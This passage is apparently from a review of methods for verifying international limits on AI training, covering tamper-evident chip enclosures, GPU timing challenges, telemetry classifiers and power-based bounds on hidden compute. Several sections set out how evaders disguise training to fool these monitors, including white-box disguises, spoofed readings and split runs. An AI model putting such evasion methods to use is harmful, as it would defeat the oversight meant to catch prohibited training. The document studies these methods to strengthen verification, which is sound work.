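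*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classifies trusted execution environments on AI chips as still needing research and development before regulators could rely on them. The protected modes it reviewed did not extend across several GPUs, so they could not cover the largest training runs, which use hundreds or thousands.

Nvidia is nevertheless about to make its monitoring compulsory for some customers. Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, reports that cloud operators outside the United States will have to run Fleet Intelligence and accept on-site physical checks, which are meant to catch smuggled chips. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) adds that Nvidia has given no start date and that the tool can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. That may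 be enough to detect that a chip has left the country, but it doesn't show what the chip is computing. The requirement does set a precedent for continuous monitoring of foreign data centres, though by the American company that sells the chips rather than by an inspectorate agreed on by several governments.

### A guard beside the chip

Several researchers want to add a second, simpler processor dedicated to monitoring the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls this a guarantee processor and places it in a tamper-proof enclosure with the chip. The combination is known as a flexHEG. The guarantee processor could check claims about how much computing went into a model, and its owners could configure it to enforce rules, such as a limit on training.

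Scher and Thiergart describe a version in which the extra processor would sit next to an existing chip. A box around the GPU or the whole server would hold the processor and destroy the GPU if anyone broke in. The processor could count the GPU's operations, save copies of its memory to compare with what the operator had declared, or control which other chips the GPU exchanges data with. An international authority could update these functions remotely. Because the processor would travel with the GPU, inspectors might not need to know where the GPU was.

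Verification doesn't require enclosures that self-destruct. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that they only have to be tamper-evident, meaning that they show when someone has opened them, provided that nobody could open a large number without being noticed. Suppose an operator has opened the enclosures of 5% of its 16,000 chips, and inspectors examine 100 at random. The chance that they miss all the opened ones is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If the operator has opened only 1%, or 160 chips, the chance is 37%, and inspectors would have to examine about 300 to reduce it to 5%. But 160 chips would need more than two months to reach the draft agreement's training limit, which leaves time for a second visit. A state's laboratories would certainly try to repair opened enclosures well enough to fool the inspectors, and the calculation assumes that they can't.

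In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test the version for existing chips in less than two years, and that building the same protection into the chips themselves would take three to five. Two years have passed, and no such device appears to be ready. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports that flexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024 and demonstrated an early prototype the same month, but that progress then seemed to stall and no project remained active. It attributes this to high costs and a lack of customers. The estimate may still be right about how long the work would take once funded.

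*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) cites a 2026 proposal for tamper-proof enclosures around AI chips, and at least one startup is developing physical protection. Amir (2026) reports in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* that AMD is building in protection against physical attack, though apparently for a line of programmable chips and not for the GPUs that train large models. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey posted on 1 December 2026, David (in Somerville), who says he is not an expert, judged that the technical tools for verification were not ready to deploy. He thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down.

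### A device both sides trust

Even a finished guarantee processor would face a political difficulty, because it would sit next to a chip that may hold a country's most valuable model, and it could observe much of what that chip does. The host country has reason to fear that the processor will copy its secrets, and the inspecting country has reason to fear that the host has altered the processor. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* acknowledges that there may be no organisation that all parties would trust with such a close view of their AI programmes.

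Current attestation doesn't solve this, because it requires everyone to trust the chip maker. China would have to accept Nvidia's word about the firmware in Chinese data centres, and the United States would have to accept a Chinese manufacturer's word about Chinese chips.

A separate guard makes the problem smaller. Scher and Thiergart thought it would be much easier to design one simple processor that both sides could trust than to redesign every AI chip to the same standard. The two sides could publish the design and use open-source software, so each could search for hidden functions. At a May 2026 workshop on verifying AI development, Adam Chlipala of MIT discussed how formal verification was becoming cheaper and could eliminate many vulnerabilities (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026). Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a design meets its specification.

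But a published design doesn't prove that the actual devices match it. The two governments would probably have to supervise production together, or let each side take apart devices it picks at random. Both options take time and can't begin until the design is settled.

### Timing a chip that nobody trusts

Monfared and colleagues asked what an inspector could learn without trustworthy hardware. They described four situations with different amounts of trust and concentrated on the hardest, in which the evader may have altered both the GPU and its host, the server that controls it. In their method, the inspector gives the GPU a problem and times the answer. The inspector can check the answer and uses its own clock, so it doesn't have to rely on anything the GPU reports about itself. A late answer suggests that the chip was busy with something else or that its memory was full.

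The researchers tried four kinds of challenge. One was a proof-of-work puzzle, in which the chip has to find an input that a scrambling function turns into a number below a target. The chip can only guess, so the time it takes depends on how many guesses it makes per second. An Nvidia T4, an older data-centre chip, averaged 19 seconds per puzzle over 300 puzzles when it was otherwise idle. The average rose to 33 seconds when it was also running a small language model, and to 52 seconds with a larger one.

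The inspector can learn very little from a single answer, because solving times depend heavily on luck. They follow an exponential distribution, so a chip with an average time of t seconds finishes within s seconds with probability 1 − e^(−s/t). The chip running the small model would finish faster than the idle chip's 19-second average about 43% of the time. Averaging the times for 100 puzzles would separate the two cases clearly, but would take nearly an hour at 33 seconds each.

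The matrix puzzle targets tensor cores, the parts of a GPU that multiply large grids of numbers. These multiplications make up more than 90% of the arithmetic in large language models, so the puzzle competes directly with AI work. On an H100, larger models slowed the puzzle answers more. To check the chip's answer, C, to the multiplication A × B, the inspector picks a random column of numbers, r, and tests whether A × (B × r) equals C × r. For grids with 32,768 rows and columns, one test takes roughly a ten-thousandth of the arithmetic of the full multiplication. A wrong answer passes each test at most half the time, so it passes all five tests that Monfared and colleagues used at most once in 32 times.

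A verifiable delay function is a long chain of calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before. Extra processors can't speed up the chain, so it shows whether the chip worked without interruption. The researchers ran 256 chains of about a million steps each on the T4. The delays mainly reflected how busy the chip's general-purpose cores were, so this test complements the matrix puzzle.

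The memory challenge tests what the chip is storing. The inspector first fills part of the chip's memory with incompressible random data. At an unpredictable moment, the inspector asks for a calculation that has to read the data in an unpredictable order. If the operator has moved the data to the server's main memory to make room for something else, the chip has to fetch it over a slower connection. With 60 gigabytes of data on an H100, this added more than 350 milliseconds, which is easy to measure. The delay revealed the presence of a model with 72 billion parameters, which didn't fit in the chip's memory alongside the data.

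The puzzles and the chains have to run continuously, which raised power use, occupied memory and noticeably slowed the models running on the chips. The memory challenge ran only at random intervals of up to two minutes and had a negligible effect on power and speed. But the inspector's data would take up most of the 80 or 94 gigabytes of memory on the H100s that Rahman and Tajdari list, and an operator serving a large permitted model could hardly agree to that. The challenge would suit chips that are supposed to be idle or doing small jobs.

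Monfared and colleagues call their measurements "heuristic indicators of usage" and say that these don't prove what a chip has computed. They set no alarm thresholds, so there are no false-positive or detection rates to compare with those of other monitors. The competing work in their tests was a model answering prompts, so the results show that a chip is busy or its memory is full, but not that it is training. The method identifies the model of GPU but not the individual chip, so inspectors would need another way to know that the right chip was responding.

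These limits matter less if an agreement orders most chips to stand idle, because any sustained delay would then need an explanation, whatever its cause. At the May workshop, Mauricio Baker of RAND outlined a broader proposal to use memory challenges, or proofs that a chip has erased its memory, as a basis for showing what a data centre is doing. Operators would not have to replace or modify their hardware.

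### The inspector's own sensors

An inspector who doesn't trust the chip's power sensor can install another. Rahman and Tajdari did this on a small scale to check their data. For 49 workloads on a desktop computer, they compared the GPU's own power readings with those of a consumer smart plug at the wall, aligning the two sets of readings in time to within half a second.

The same comparison could expose forged telemetry. Suppose the eight GPUs in a server report 300 watts each, or 2,400 in total, and the fans, memory and other parts normally use about 2,000. If the inspector's meter at the wall shows 6,500 watts, 2,100 are unexplained. A forger would have to keep the reported numbers consistent with a meter they didn't control, which is why Rahman and Tajdari recommend measuring at several levels, from the chip up to the whole building. A discrepancy smaller than the normal variation in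 the rest of the server's power use would still go unnoticed.

*AViD Workshop 2026* argues that evidence from trusted hardware inside a state's own data centre is probably not enough by itself against that state, and that outside measurement is likely to resist some kinds of manipulation better. It also counts the low resolution of power meters and similar sensors as an advantage, because less detailed readings reveal fewer commercial secrets. The host country might still worry that a sensor records more than its owner admits. The workshop's participants saw a role for open-source designs here too, and a current probe is much simpler to examine than a processor.

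Rahman's project on Manifund aims to replace built-in telemetry with external sensors. Rahman plans to build a small cluster with six consumer GPUs and surround it with a thermal camera, microphones, temperature and magnetic sensors, and a coil that measures current from outside the cable. The budget is about $1,260 for the sensors and the small computer that records their readings, compared with roughly $11,200 for the machines they will monitor. According to the project page, the experiments have not yet been run, so it is too early to say how well these signals identify training.

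Using many sensors should help more against spoofing than against mimicry. Someone who forges readings has to make heat, sound, magnetism and current all agree, and each extra sensor adds work. But all four depend largely on how much power the chip uses, so a disguised workload that matches the expected power draw may match much of the rest too.

The sensors also have to stay in the evader's building, so inspectors need to know that nobody has moved or altered them and that they still measure the right chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest physical inspections and security cameras to confirm that nobody is modifying insecure chips, and the same precautions could protect the sensors. Both are available now, which gives inspector-owned sensors a considerable advantage over enclosures and guarantee processors if governments want an agreement soon. But inspectors would need regular access to the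 data centre, which some governments may be reluctant to give.

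## How well do GPU monitors detect disguised training?

An evader who can't falsify a monitor's readings can still change the workload. Rahman and Tajdari tested how often that would succeed, in what appears to be the broadest trial of a compute monitor so far. They recorded nine signals once a second on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop card to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. The signals were power draw, temperature, memory in use, how busy the chip and its memory were, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in and out over the chip's link to the rest of the computer.

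The recordings cover 1,404 runs and about 117 hours of chip time, an average of five minutes per run. Of these runs, 867 were training, and the researchers tried to disguise 421 of those. Another 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

Rahman and Tajdari cut the recordings into short windows, usually of 30 seconds, and reduced each window to 166 numbers describing the signals' levels, spread and repeating patterns. They then trained a random forest, here 400 decision trees that vote on an answer. The version they propose for deployment uses two forests. The first detects whether the chip is doing machine learning, and the second classifies that machine learning as training or inference. The second forest uses how the signals vary over time rather than absolute levels such as average power, so an evader gains nothing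 by matching the typical levels of another chip.

The classifier classified 98.2% of windows correctly. The paper presents this figure as a baseline for ordinary work, but the figure covers 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so it must include disguised training too. The test runs were not in the training data, but other runs of the same workload could be, so the figure mostly measures how well the classifier recognises kinds of work it was trained on.

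The classifier also worked well on unfamiliar chips when the work was undisguised. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it was right at least 99% of the time. But classifiers trained on a single consumer card were often wrong more than half the time on data-centre GPUs. Inspectors might therefore not need new recordings for every new chip, provided they start with a varied collection.

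### Five rounds of disguise

In each of five rounds, the researchers designed new disguises to exploit the current classifier's weaknesses, then retrained the classifier on examples and sometimes gave it new measurements. This produced 20 families of disguise in six broad classes. The table shows the range of detection rates in each round, first for the existing classifier and then for one retrained on other disguises but not the family being tested.

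| Round | Broad class of disguise | Before retraining | Retrained, family held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how hard the chip works | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory, or imitating other work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Passing training off as inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combinations, on one GPU | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Spreading training over several GPUs | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
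| 5 | White-box disguises | 6–100% | 43–87% |

Once the classifier had trained on examples of a family of disguises, it detected every further run from that family, but this was weak evidence of how well it would detect a new disguise. After round four, it caught every disguise from the first four rounds, yet in round five it detected only 6% of the runs that used one new disguise.

The held-out results are more informative. The mean detection rate was 95.2% over the 18 families that didn't use knowledge of the classifier, and 92.2% over all 20. (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* mistakenly gives the held-out mean as 98.2%, which is the overall accuracy.) These averages count every family equally, so they apply to an evader who picks a disguise at random, but one who can test disguises beforehand will pick the most effective. The classifier detected five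 of the 20 families less than 90% of the time. It detected one of those five only 59% of the time, even though that disguise required no knowledge of the classifier.

In round five the evader could examine the round-four classifier. This produced two families, one of which trained a whole model. The retrained classifier detected that family 87% of the time when it was left out of the classifier's training data. It detected the other family 43% of the time. That family used lightweight fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model through a small set of added weights. The lower rate matters less for an agreement that covers only building new models from scratch than for one that also restricts changes to existing models.

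Both figures probably overstate the monitor's performance. The evader had studied the old classifier, so 43% and 87% show how well disguises made for one version work against its successor. The researchers had also added more measurements of memory use to the successor after a disguise exploited a gap there, so even the held-out families had influenced its design. The experiment had no sixth round in which the evader could study the new version. Rahman and Tajdari call for more such rounds to find out whether a classifier can become resistant or an evader with inside knowledge will always evade it. They describe round five as "a disaster scenario for governance", though *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload* argues that it would be the normal case between states.

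The classifier detected each of the four multi-GPU families at least 99.6% of the time. This is the most encouraging result for inspectors, because no one could train a frontier model on a single chip. Rahman and Tajdari attribute the high detection rate to patterns in the traffic between GPUs, which have to keep exchanging results when they train a model together. None of their nine signals measures this traffic directly, so the classifier must be detecting its effects on those signals. However, all four families date from round four, before the evader had seen how the classifier worked.

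### Does energy give training away?

Rahman and Tajdari suggest that energy may become a more important clue as evaders learn to defeat the others, because ordinary training requires the extra computation of the backward pass. But a power meter doesn't count tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes, so the same reading could mean 300,000 tokens of inference or 100,000 tokens of training. Inspectors can use this threefold difference to expose an evader only if they have a reliable token count, and the count would normally come from the operator. Even then, the energy used per token in honest inference varies with the model and how the operator serves it.

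The argument concerns total energy, but the deployment version's forest separates training from inference using only the shape and rhythm of the signals. An evader can change those without changing the total.

Total energy might still limit how much hidden computing is possible. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how tight that limit would be. They measured the energy of a single arithmetic operation on an Nvidia A100 and found that it ranged from about 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules, depending mainly on the number format and partly on the values in the calculation. Knowing the format narrows the range for the declared work, but doesn't reduce it to one value. Inspectors have to accept any total that honest work could have produced, which leaves some energy for hidden work:

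hidden operations ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × declared operations + ΔE] / r_hidden

Here r_high and r_low are the most and the least energy that a declared operation might use, r_hidden is the least that a hidden one might use, and ΔE is the uncertainty about the energy the chip uses for everything else. Suppose an operator declares 100 operations that could use one or two units each, a hidden operation uses one unit, and ΔE is zero. A reading of 200 units could come from 100 declared operations using two units each, or from 100 declared and 100 hidden operations using one unit each. The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

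With the A100 figures, a perfect meter could fail to rule out hidden computing of up to 1.16 times the chip's capacity. The limit can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. If hidden work has to use the number format usual for training, the limit falls to 0.66. The calculation assumes that every uncertain quantity simultaneously takes the value that most helps the evader, which may be impossible. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues matched the energy of an honest run while hiding operations equal to 41% of capacity. Those operations were filler arithmetic, and real training would be harder to fit in.

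The limit would fall to about 0.34 if inspectors could re-run the declared work and knew the chip's clock speed. It would fall to 0.059 with further assumptions about the hidden workload and the power the chip draws for everything else. But no method of reading the clock speed independently is ready to deploy, and re-running the work achieves very little without one. Even 5.9% of a large data centre's capacity could be enough to reach the draft agreement's training limit within two weeks.

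Another physical quantity, arithmetic intensity, is no better at separating training from inference. It is the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. A weight typically takes up two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a chip performs about one operation per byte when it processes one token at a time and about 500 when it processes 500 together. Training processes many tokens together, but so does inference when a model reads a long prompt.

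Rahman and Tajdari measured 286 non-training configurations on an H100, and 101 of them (35.3%) had an arithmetic intensity in the range typical of training. They deliberately looked for difficult cases, so this figure does not estimate the false-positive rate in a real data centre. But the result shows that a fixed cut-off for arithmetic intensity would wrongly flag some common kinds of inference as training, which is why the researchers turned to patterns over time.

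### Why most alarms could be false

In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, 97.4% of the windows that the classifier flagged as training did contain training. The error rates they report imply that a little over half of all the windows contained training. In a data centre whose operator mostly obeys the rules, that share might be tiny, and nearly all of the same classifier's alarms would then be false.

The paper reports a recall of 98.9% and a false-positive rate of 3.06%. If one window in 1,000 contained training, only about 3% of the classifier's alarms would be true. Out of 100,000 windows, it would flag 99 of the 100 that contain training and 3,057 of the 99,900 that don't. If a disguise cut recall to 43%, the share of true alarms would fall to 1.4%.

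The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, a thirtieth of the measured rate, for half of the alarms to be true. Inspectors could lower it by requiring a higher probability of training before raising an alarm, but they would then be most likely to miss disguised training, because it looks less like ordinary training.

### Pooling evidence over time

Inspectors could count alarms over a whole day, which contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, instead of acting on a single window. If errors in different windows were independent, a chip doing only permitted work would cause about 88 false alarms a day, and the count would rarely differ from that by more than 30. A chip training under a disguise that cut detection to 43% of windows would cause about 1,240 alarms. Inspectors could then ignore every chip with fewer than 150 alarms a day and make almost no mistakes, even if only one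 chip in 1,000 was training.

But errors are unlikely to be independent, because a chip often does the same kind of work for many windows in a row. At the opposite extreme, the classifier might always flag 3.06% of permitted workloads and never flag the rest. If one of 1,000 chips was training, the classifier would then flag that chip and about 31 chips running permitted workloads all day, and inspectors could not tell them apart even after a year of observation. Inspectors could investigate each flagged workload once and exempt the permitted ones from then on. But each exemption widens the range of behaviour that the monitor accepts and gives an evader something else to imitate.

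The truth must lie between these extremes, but the experiment doesn't show where. Its 26,496 windows overlap by half and come from only 1,396 runs, so they provide far fewer than 26,496 independent tests.

A simulation also suggests that missed training can cluster under particular disguises. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) considers a meter on a whole building's power supply. When many chips train one model, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and the building's power draw rises and falls with them. The researchers designed a tracker that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulated five-minute windows, at a false-positive rate of 1%, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training. It also remained effective against seven of eight disguise strategies, but the other hid training in up to 73%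 of windows.

The researchers then pooled the windows with a method that lets inspectors stop at any time. For each window, they calculated p, roughly the share of 5,000 simulated windows of permitted work that looked at least as suspicious. They converted p into a weight, e = 1/(2√p), and kept a running product of the weights through the day. A window with p = 1% multiplies the product by five, one with p = 25% leaves it unchanged, and one with p = 100%, the least suspicious value, halves it. The alarm sounds when the product exceeds 1,000. In permitted work the weights average no more than one, so if the windows are independent, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below one in 1,000 however long inspectors watch.

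In 2,000 simulated days of permitted work, the method raised three false alarms, close to the intended rate. Within six hours, it caught every run that used one form of the most effective disguise. It caught 44% of runs using a stronger form within an hour and 87% within a day. For nearly all the runs it missed, the evidence didn't build up over time, so this test would probably never have caught them. The tracker flagged some disguised runs in almost every window and others hardly more often than permitted work. If windows had been independent, with 27% flagged in disguised runs and 1% in permitted work, a day's observation would have exposed every disguised run.

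Kimpson and colleagues held each run's rhythm and background load fixed for the whole day, so windows from the same run resemble one another. They also simulated the building's power draw, because operators keep such measurements private. They warn that false alarms at a real site could be more correlated than in their model, for instance if the same background work continued for weeks. Inspectors would need recordings from each site to find out.

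### What the largest experiment left out

Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs in a single machine, and the largest model they trained had 70 billion parameters. They expect larger clusters to be easier to recognise because their chips have to communicate so much, which is plausible but untested. *open telemetry as a first metrological layer for technical* proposes to supply the missing data by publishing labelled readings from publicly funded machines. One candidate is Alps, a Swiss system with more than 10,000 Nvidia GPUs. Commercial laboratories have comparable machines, but probably wouldn't say what their chips were doing at each moment. Public data would help inspectors learn what normal work looks like at that scale, though volunteers would presumably have little reason to contribute realistic examples of disguised training.

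All the disguises used PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building and training models. An evader who wrote custom low-level code could control the chip's activity more finely, and nobody knows how much that would lower detection. A state could afford the programmers. The results for data-centre operators also assume protected readings, which no existing device fully provides.

The sample of permitted work was also narrow. It included no inference for many users at once, which is probably the most common permitted work in a commercial data centre, and none of the routine data processing that surrounds it. The false-positive rate could therefore be higher or lower in practice, and it might change over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as they converge, so a classifier could lose accuracy even if nobody tries to fool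 it.

The smart plug on the researchers' desktop computer did show a difference in power draw that the nine signals missed. The parts of the computer other than the GPU drew 68 to 80 watts during ordinary machine learning and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts during four of the disguise families, because those disguises kept the main processor busy. In a shared server, other jobs could also raise the processor's power draw, so inspectors would have to know what else the machine was running.

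### Other monitors

*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, tested a simpler monitor on one GPU. The monitor learned only from power traces of Llama language models being trained, and measured how far any new trace departed from them. Traces from training Qwen, another family of language models, were close to the Llama traces. Traces from inference and from training ResNet-50, an image-recognition model, were farther away. BERT, an older kind of language model, fell near the boundary.

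The Qwen result supports the idea that training has a recognisable rhythm that carries over from one model family to another. But the paper's abstract doesn't mention disguised training, and this design looks poorly suited to detecting it. The design looks for workloads that resemble ordinary training, so an evader would only have to make training look unusual. A monitor that accepts only known permitted work is harder to evade, because the disguised workload has to resemble something on the permitted list.

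*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* comes closest to replicating Rahman and Tajdari's experiment. Instead of the chip's own readings, it used an external probe that measured the current of one H200 about ten million times a second. A two-stage random forest classified five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads as training, inference or other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. Most of the useful information lay at low frequencies, and accuracy was still about 95% when the researchers kept only one measurement in 256.

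They then tested the classifier on four disguises, leaving each one out of its training data in turn. It detected three of them at least 99% of the time. The fourth was similar to the one Rahman and Tajdari had the most trouble detecting, and the classifier detected it between 48% and 88% of the time. The two monitors used quite different instruments, so their agreement suggests that the difficulty lies in the small trace this kind of training leaves, and that a faster probe doesn't remove that difficulty for a classifier that summarises a whole recording.

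Adding a rule that looked for a brief event within the recording raised detection of the fourth disguise to at least 98%. The researchers designed the rule after seeing which disguise had succeeded, so this was closer to a test on a known disguise than on an unseen one. They set the rule's threshold to cause no additional false alarms on the recordings used to choose it, but it did cause some on held-out recordings. The experiment also didn't test an evader who knew about the rule.

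*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* shows how poorly such a classifier can perform on data from a different setup. It tested the two published versions of the random forest from the earlier probe study on new recordings from an H200. The version trained without disguises completely missed one run of hidden training. The version trained with disguises caught that run and two similar ones, but it also labelled every window of prefill, the stage of inference in which a model reads a prompt, as training. Pooling can't correct this error, because more prefill only produces more false alarms. Differences in recording equipment and workloads make the two studies hard to compare directly, but inspectors would face such differences too.

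The same paper reports much better results from a monitor that learned only from the declared work. When it learned from complete recordings of that work, the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of training windows, including windows disguised in any of five ways. It raised an alarm when it flagged three of five successive windows. On a separate test day, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds.

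An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip is doing something undeclared. Undeclared work unrelated to AI kept it in alarm 99.8% of the time. Its success also depended on a short list of declared work: one small model reading prompts, the same model generating text, and an idle chip. The disguises did not adapt to the monitor, and they did not include the kind that had caused problems for both earlier classifiers.

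The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for more than eight of those hours. The test included only 28 minutes of text generation and no prefill. The monitor raised no false alarms during text generation, but 28 minutes is too short to rule out a true rate of about six an hour.

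## What would disguise cost a state?

A monitor that an evader can fool may still protect an agreement if fooling it is too difficult, expensive or risky. The state has to find a disguise that works, run the prohibited training under it for weeks or months, and risk discovery in the meantime. The research on intruders suggests that finding a disguise is usually easy. It is a poor guide to the expense of running one, because filler calls used almost no computing resources, while filler computation takes up time on an AI chip.

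### Finding a disguise

Wagner and Soto spent a few hours exploring attacks on pH, and a search by Giffin and colleagues later found gaps in a similar monitor within seconds. Disguises for AI chips take longer to develop but still require little chip time. Rahman and Tajdari's whole experiment, including all the ordinary work they recorded for comparison, used about 117 hours of chip time, which is about seven minutes on a thousand chips.

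The larger expense is probably the engineers and what they need to test a disguise, which is either a copy of the monitor or a good imitation of it. They also need to know that a disguise that works on one machine will work on thousands. Nobody has published a test of that, but Han and colleagues found that disguises developed on one small processor were less convincing on another of the same model.

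A state may also have to pay for a disguise more than once. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught every known disguise after retraining, so the state's engineers might have to revise theirs after each update. But retraining helps only if inspectors obtain examples of the disguise, and a state that succeeds in hiding its AI training won't supply any.

### Running it for months

Published estimates of how much disguise would slow training vary widely, and two of the best known are not measurements. Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought that an operator could defeat many high-level measurements by making training 20% slower, which they considered acceptable for a state. They offered the figure as an example, before anyone had run systematic trials on AI chips. Elsewhere they refer to a 20% increase in cost, which is a slightly smaller penalty. If a disguise removes a fraction p of a chip's training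 throughput, a T-day run takes T/(1 − p) days. A 20% loss of throughput therefore turns a 100-day run into a 125-day run, while a 20% increase in running time would make it 120 days.

Rahman and Tajdari reached the opposite conclusion. They argued that an evader who can't falsify the readings can only do less training per hour, and they called the economics of this "unviable at frontier scale". But they reported detection rates and no slowdowns, and left the question of how much performance an evader with inside knowledge would lose to future research.

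Part of the disagreement is about whether a company or a government would be paying for the disguise. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) put the cost of training a frontier model at around $100 million, based on 2024 research, and expected it to rise. At that price, stretching a run from 100 days to 125 would add about $25 million if the cost rose in proportion to the time. A company might not be able to justify the expense, but a government prepared to spend billions of dollars could easily afford it. It would worry more about the delay and about getting enough chips, because an agreement that tracks chips would stop it from buying more.

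Two sets of measurements now exist. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* reports how much four disguises slowed training on a single H200, across 17 language models. Throughput, measured in training tokens processed per second, fell by 28.1% to 69.3% compared with ordinary fine-tuning of the same model. This measure doesn't account for how much the model learns from each token.

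That omission matters because a disguise can leave the chips running at full speed and still make training less efficient. In their simulations of a meter on a building's power supply, Kimpson and colleagues found one strategy that often evaded their best detector and did not reduce throughput. When they tried it in real training on a small scale, the model needed 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text.

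The table converts each estimate into the length of a run that would take 100 days without a disguise.

| Source | Estimated penalty | Basis | Length of a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 20% slower | judgement, given as an example | 125 days |
| Rahman and Tajdari | unviable at frontier scale | argument, no figure | not stated |
| *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* | 28.1–69.3% slower | measured on one chip | 139–326 days |
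| Kimpson and colleagues | 93–267% more computation | measured in small-scale training | 193–367 days |

All the measured penalties are higher than 20%, which counts against Scher and Thiergart's example, but they don't establish how large a state's penalty would be. The researchers were mainly trying to avoid detection and didn't search systematically for disguises with smaller penalties, so a team with more time might find some. On the other hand, detectors caught most of these disguises most of the time, so some of the figures are penalties for disguises that fail. Nobody has measured either kind of penalty on a large cluster, where any disruption may carry a larger penalty because chips wait for one another.

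The penalty also depends on the monitor. Kimpson and colleagues hid 88% of five-minute windows, without losing throughput, from simpler detectors designed to recognize training by a fixed rhythm. Only a detector that could follow a drifting rhythm forced the evader into the strategy that spoiled learning. That detector needs only two meter readings a second, so inspectors may be able to greatly increase the penalty at little cost to themselves.

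Physics may set a minimum on the energy a disguised computation needs, though researchers haven't located it precisely. In their separate work on limiting hidden computing by its energy use, Kimpson and colleagues had to allow for operations that use as little as 0.51 picojoules each. Operations that use this little energy multiply by zero and compute nothing useful. When they instead measured two realistic pieces of a language model, each additional operation used 2.54 and 3.21 picojoules, five or six times as much. The same unexplained energy could therefore hide much less useful computing than the 0.51 figure suggests. But they measured a few configurations on one chip and warned that their figures are not a lower bound for all useful computation.

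### When both sides can read the detector

Rahman and Tajdari compared their white-box test to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its classifier. A state might not need to steal the classifier. If American and Chinese inspectors monitored each other's data centres, each government would want to know what the other's equipment recorded and how it classified the data, because a detector might copy secrets or produce false accusations.

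If both governments have examined the detector, a government that decides to cheat already knows how it works. White-box evasion would then be the normal case under a treaty, and monitoring plans would need to assume the lower detection rates found in white-box tests.

A high running cost may not deter disguise either. A government that wants military advantage doesn't have to recover the expense, and neither does a group that wants to use a model to cause mass harm. If they can obtain enough chips, they can accept the inefficiency and wait.

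One reply is that inspectors can combine an open detector with a secret that they keep replacing, like the random mask for system calls. Two governments could agree on a public algorithm. Inspectors could then keep secret which chips, hours and measurements they examine closely, and draw a new selection each time.

If inspectors made a thorough check on one day in a hundred, chosen at random, and the check always exposed hidden training, a 100-day run would have a 63% chance of being checked at least once. If a disguise stretched the run to 326 days, the chance would rise to 96%. A disguise that slows training can therefore make detection more likely. This calculation assumes that the operator can't stop the training and remove the evidence once inspectors announce themselves. It also assumes that the check can recognise the disguise, because random timing helps little if it can't.

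Overlapping checks are another possible defence. Rahman and Tajdari argue that an evader facing monitors on the chip, the cluster and the building has to satisfy all of them at once, so the costs add up. Their smart plug results gave this some support, but they didn't test a complete layered system. Extra layers may add little if they all draw on the same evidence, as with the graph detectors that Goyal and colleagues ran together.

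Larger and longer projects are also harder to hide. A project on thousands of chips needs technicians, managers and electricity, and any of the people involved may talk. Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to work and note that they have strong precedents. The longer the project runs, the greater the chance that someone talks, or that there is a surprise visit or an accident that brings in outsiders.

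Repeated readings from one monitor don't necessarily accumulate in the same way. Kimpson and colleagues' simulated power meter, for example, missed some runs all day. The argument from duration is therefore stronger for a varied set of checks than for a single instrument.

How much a state fears exposure depends on what it expects to happen next, and no experiment can measure that fear. A government that expected its rivals to resume training at once might hesitate at a 10% risk of discovery, while one that expected a diplomatic protest might accept a 50% risk if it thought the finished model would be decisive.

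### Splitting a run

An evader could also divide a large run into pieces that each look too small to matter. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring, after the practice of breaking a large bank transaction into smaller ones to avoid reporting rules. A developer might partly train a model with one cloud provider, then move the weights to another and continue there. Or it might train on several providers' machines at once, with those machines exchanging updates.

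Seferis and Fist argue that inspectors could probably detect both. They assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can support frontier training, and that these providers verify their customers' identities and report large jobs to one another or to a central regulator. The reports could identify customers by code instead of by name. Providers already collect most of the necessary information, such as the hardware a customer has reserved and the traffic between machines.

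Under their method, each provider first sorts jobs by whether their total operations, operations per second and traffic between machines exceed set thresholds. A job that exceeds all three thresholds counts as training, and one that exceeds only one or two counts as possible training. The threshold for total operations has to be far below the legal limit to catch the pieces of a divided run, and they suggest a hundredth of that limit.

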